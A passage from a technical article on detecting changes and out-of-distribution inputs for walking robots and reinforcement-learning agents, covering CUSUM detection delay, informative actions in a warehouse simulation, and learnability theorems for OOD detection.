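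| 0.3 mm | 0.045 | 307 steps | 461 steps |

A shift one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to detect, while making false alarms a thousand times rarer lengthens the delay by only half. The law becomes exact as false alarms become very rare. In that limit, no other method has a shorter worst-case delay, so a detector that is slow to flag a subtle change can still be as fast as is possible with the available data.

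CUSUM achieves this only if *T*₀ and *T*₁ are correct. Suppose slip on the real floor has always averaged 4 mm, but the engineer took 3 mm from the simulator. False alarms then come about every 600 steps, or every 12 seconds, instead of once in several hours. This is the statistical reason for setting thresholds from real movement, as Munn and colleagues did for RAPT.

Engineers rarely know *T*₁ in advance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest choosing a minimum size of change and then, at each step, using whichever change of at least that size best fits the recent data. A robot also has many sensor readings, whose exact probabilities are hard to calculate. In *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025) train a neural network to estimate how the log-probability of the next state would change if that state were slightly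 different. They use these estimates in place of the exact probabilities, and they tested the method by detecting switches between activities in recordings of human movement. Their detector still compares a model of the old dynamics with a model of the new ones, so it needs data from both.

### Actions that reveal a change

The information number depends on what the agent does. A robot that stands still on a level floor stays where it is whether the floor is dry or oily. *T*₀ and *T*₁ then predict the same next state, so ℓ is zero and no detector can find the change until the robot moves.

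Even an active policy may produce little information about a change. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a warehouse whose manager decides how much stock to order while customer demand shifts to a higher pattern. In a warehouse with room for 20 items, the policy that minimised costs before the change had an information number of 2.56, while the most informative policy had 8.45. By the delay law, the cost-minimising policy takes about 3.3 times as long to reveal the change.

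Always ordering for information would waste money, so the method uses two thresholds. The manager follows the cheapest policy while *W* (or a similar statistic) is below the lower threshold, switches to the most informative policy when it is between the two, and switches to the best policy for the new demand when it is above the upper one. With a high penalty for lost sales, the average cost was 5,051, compared with 5,678 for a single threshold and 4,229 for a manager who knew exactly when demand changed. The gain was smaller in a warehouse with room for only 10 items, where the cheapest policy was already nearly as informative as the best one.

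In their later warehouse simulation, Chen and colleagues show why the two aims conflict. A manager who expects low demand keeps little stock. If demand rises, the warehouse sells out, and its records show only what it sold, not what customers wanted. Detecting a rise in average demand from two to four items a day took 175 days under the policy with the best reward. It took 19 days under a policy that kept the warehouse full, with a slightly lower false-alarm rate.

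Walking robots could face the same trade-off, since a cautious gait that never pushes hard against the floor provides little information about the floor's grip. Miki and colleagues suggest that an uncertain robot should probe the ground with a foot, which resembles the two-threshold strategy. But a hard push on an oily floor may make the robot fall, whereas an informative action costs a warehouse only money.

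Adaptation depends on informative actions too, because the odds between two training worlds change by the same log-likelihood ratios. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, write the probability of a world *w* after a history as

P(*w* | history) ∝ P(*w*) · ∏ P(reward, next state | state, action, *w*)

The policy does not appear in the formula, so it affects the estimate only through the history it produces. A policy trained for reward across many worlds can learn to take informative actions when they lead to more reward later. A separate detector is limited to the evidence produced by whatever actions the policy takes, unless an engineer connects the two.

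If two worlds make every recorded step equally likely, each factor in the formula is the same for both, so their odds stay at the starting value and CUSUM's *W* stays at zero. If this happens only because the robot stood still, a different action may separate the two worlds. Neither approach can distinguish worlds that remain equally likely under every possible action, as with the heavy and light quadrotors that fly identically.

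Identical histories in two environments are dangerous when the environments will later differ. For example, a floor with an invisible patch of oil two metres ahead gives a walking agent the same history as a dry floor until its foot touches the oil.

### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

CUSUM starts from a description of the change, whereas most of the detectors in earlier sections trained only on normal data and had to recognise anything abnormal. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. It defines OOD detection as learnable if a single algorithm approaches the best performance available in a chosen class of detectors as it receives more normal data, for every combination of normal and abnormal inputs under consideration. The paper measures performance by risk, the average loss from wrong decisions,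 or by AUROC.

The slip example shows why this is hard. Suppose normal slips average 3 mm, half of all inputs are abnormal, and a detector flags any single slip above some threshold. The best threshold is 4.5 mm if abnormal slips average 6 mm, but 3.5 mm if they average 4 mm. The normal data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't determine which threshold to choose from normal data alone, however much it has.

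Fang and colleagues prove four impossibility theorems. Two of them use the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of detectors is by the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way.

| Inputs considered | Measure | OOD detection is not learnable if |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, including overlap between normal and abnormal | Risk | The class contains at least two detectors that divide the inputs differently |
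| All cases, including overlap | AUROC | Two scoring rules in the class rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders |
| No overlap | Risk | For every input, some detector in the class flags it; the VC dimension is finite; and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept as normal |
| No overlap | AUROC | For every input, some scoring rule ranks it as the most abnormal; the rules' pairwise comparisons have a finite VC dimension *d*; and there are at least (28*d* + 14) · log(14*d* + 7) possible inputs |

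The conditions for overlapping inputs are so weak that practically every useful class of detectors meets them. The conditions for inputs that never overlap are also easy to meet, because common neural networks have a finite VC dimension and accept infinitely many inputs.

The same paper identifies cases where detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible inputs and normal and abnormal ones never overlap, detection is learnable under AUROC exactly when the class always contains a perfect ranking (given the condition on scoring rules in the last row of the table). If there are finitely many possible normal distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable under risk exactly when, for each normal distribution, one detector can be nearly the best against every kind of abnormal data that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single OOD detection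 algorithm will work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that some of the negative results depend on how strict the definition is. Learning is uniform if one sample size is enough for every distribution under consideration, and non-uniform if the algorithm may need more data for some distributions than for others. Their results for inputs described by several continuous numbers are as follows:

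| What the engineer can assume | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal inputs never overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Possible | Possible if the normal range has a known maximum width |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within a known limit | Possible | Possible if the normal range has a known maximum width |
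| They never overlap, and the normal range is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Impossible | Impossible |
| As in the previous row, and the normal data have a continuous density | Possible | Impossible, even with a known maximum width |

A lack of overlap is therefore not enough, even under the more lenient definition. If 10% of inputs are abnormal, a detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 10%, and no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below 9% in every case without overlap.

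A known distance helps because it allows a simple detector. If every abnormal posture differs from every normal one by more than 5° in at least one joint, the detector can accept any posture within 5° of a recorded normal one in all joints without ever accepting an abnormal one. It raises false alarms until the recordings cover the normal range. For a robot with 12 joints that each move through 100°, covering every combination of joint angles would take 10¹² recordings. Normal walking uses only a small part of that range, so covering it would take far fewer.

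These theorems rule out guarantees against every possible fault, but they don't prove that a particular detector will fail on a particular fault. The test of the 6 mm floor worked because the example specified the size of the noise, the shift was large, and the test used ten slips together. A single slip of 4.5 mm could easily come from either floor, but ten slips averaging 6 mm are extremely unlikely on the 3 mm floor. Treating a stretch of history as one input can therefore greatly reduce overlap if the change lasts long enough.

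### Changes that are too short or come too late

A brief change may end before a detector has enough evidence. If the slip rises by 0.3 mm for 100 steps and then returns to normal, *W* gains about 4.5 on average, a third of the 13.8 required for detection. Banerjee and colleagues' method for successive changes also assumes long gaps between them, because the detector has to identify the new dynamics before it can look for the next change.

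Adaptation can have trouble with a lasting change that comes late in a run. Ortega and colleagues assume that the world is drawn at the start of each run and stays fixed until the end, so the ideal memory gives old and new evidence equal weight. Suppose the robot walks 1,000 steps on the 1 mm floor and then moves to the 3 mm floor. Because it infers a single floor from the whole walk, it favours the 2 mm floor after 333 steps on the new floor and the correct one only after 3,000, which takes a minute.

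This could help explain why the robot hand did worse when its physics changed partway through a trial than when researchers erased its memory. CUSUM avoids the problem because *W* cannot fall below zero, so a long normal period does not count against a later change. A policy can avoid it if conditions change during training runs, so that the network learns to discount old evidence. RMA limits the problem by using only the last half second of movement.

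Both approaches also depend on having a useful response to the change. In the warehouse, the manager could switch to the best policy for the new demand because the researchers had specified that demand in advance. No such policy exists for an unforeseen fault in a robot, so only a general fallback, such as standing still, is available.

A policy can adapt only if it has learned a behaviour that works in the new conditions. Ortega and colleagues warn that training for the best average result produces strategies that are brittle when the model is wrong. They suggest changing the mix of training worlds according to how well the strategy performs in each. GRAM uses an adversary for a similar purpose.

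| Assumption | Separate detector | Implicit adaptation | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of training | The normal data include ordinary but rare events | The real world is close to one of the training worlds | The detector raises false alarms; the policy acts on the nearest wrong world |
| Source of calibration data | The data come from the conditions that the engineer wants to call normal | None needed after training, but the simulated ranges have to be realistic | Thresholds from simulation respond to harmless differences; thresholds from a faulty robot hide the fault |
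| Informative actions | The policy happens to act in ways that reveal the change | The policy acts in ways that separate the training worlds | The alarm comes late or never; the estimate stays near its starting value |
| Persistence of the change | The change lasts longer than the detection delay | Conditions hold long enough for the estimate to catch up | The detector misses the change; the policy acts on outdated conditions |
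| Available safe response | A fallback exists that is safer than continuing, and there is time to use it | Training included a behaviour that works in the new conditions | A correct alarm does not prevent damage; a correct estimate does not prevent a fall |
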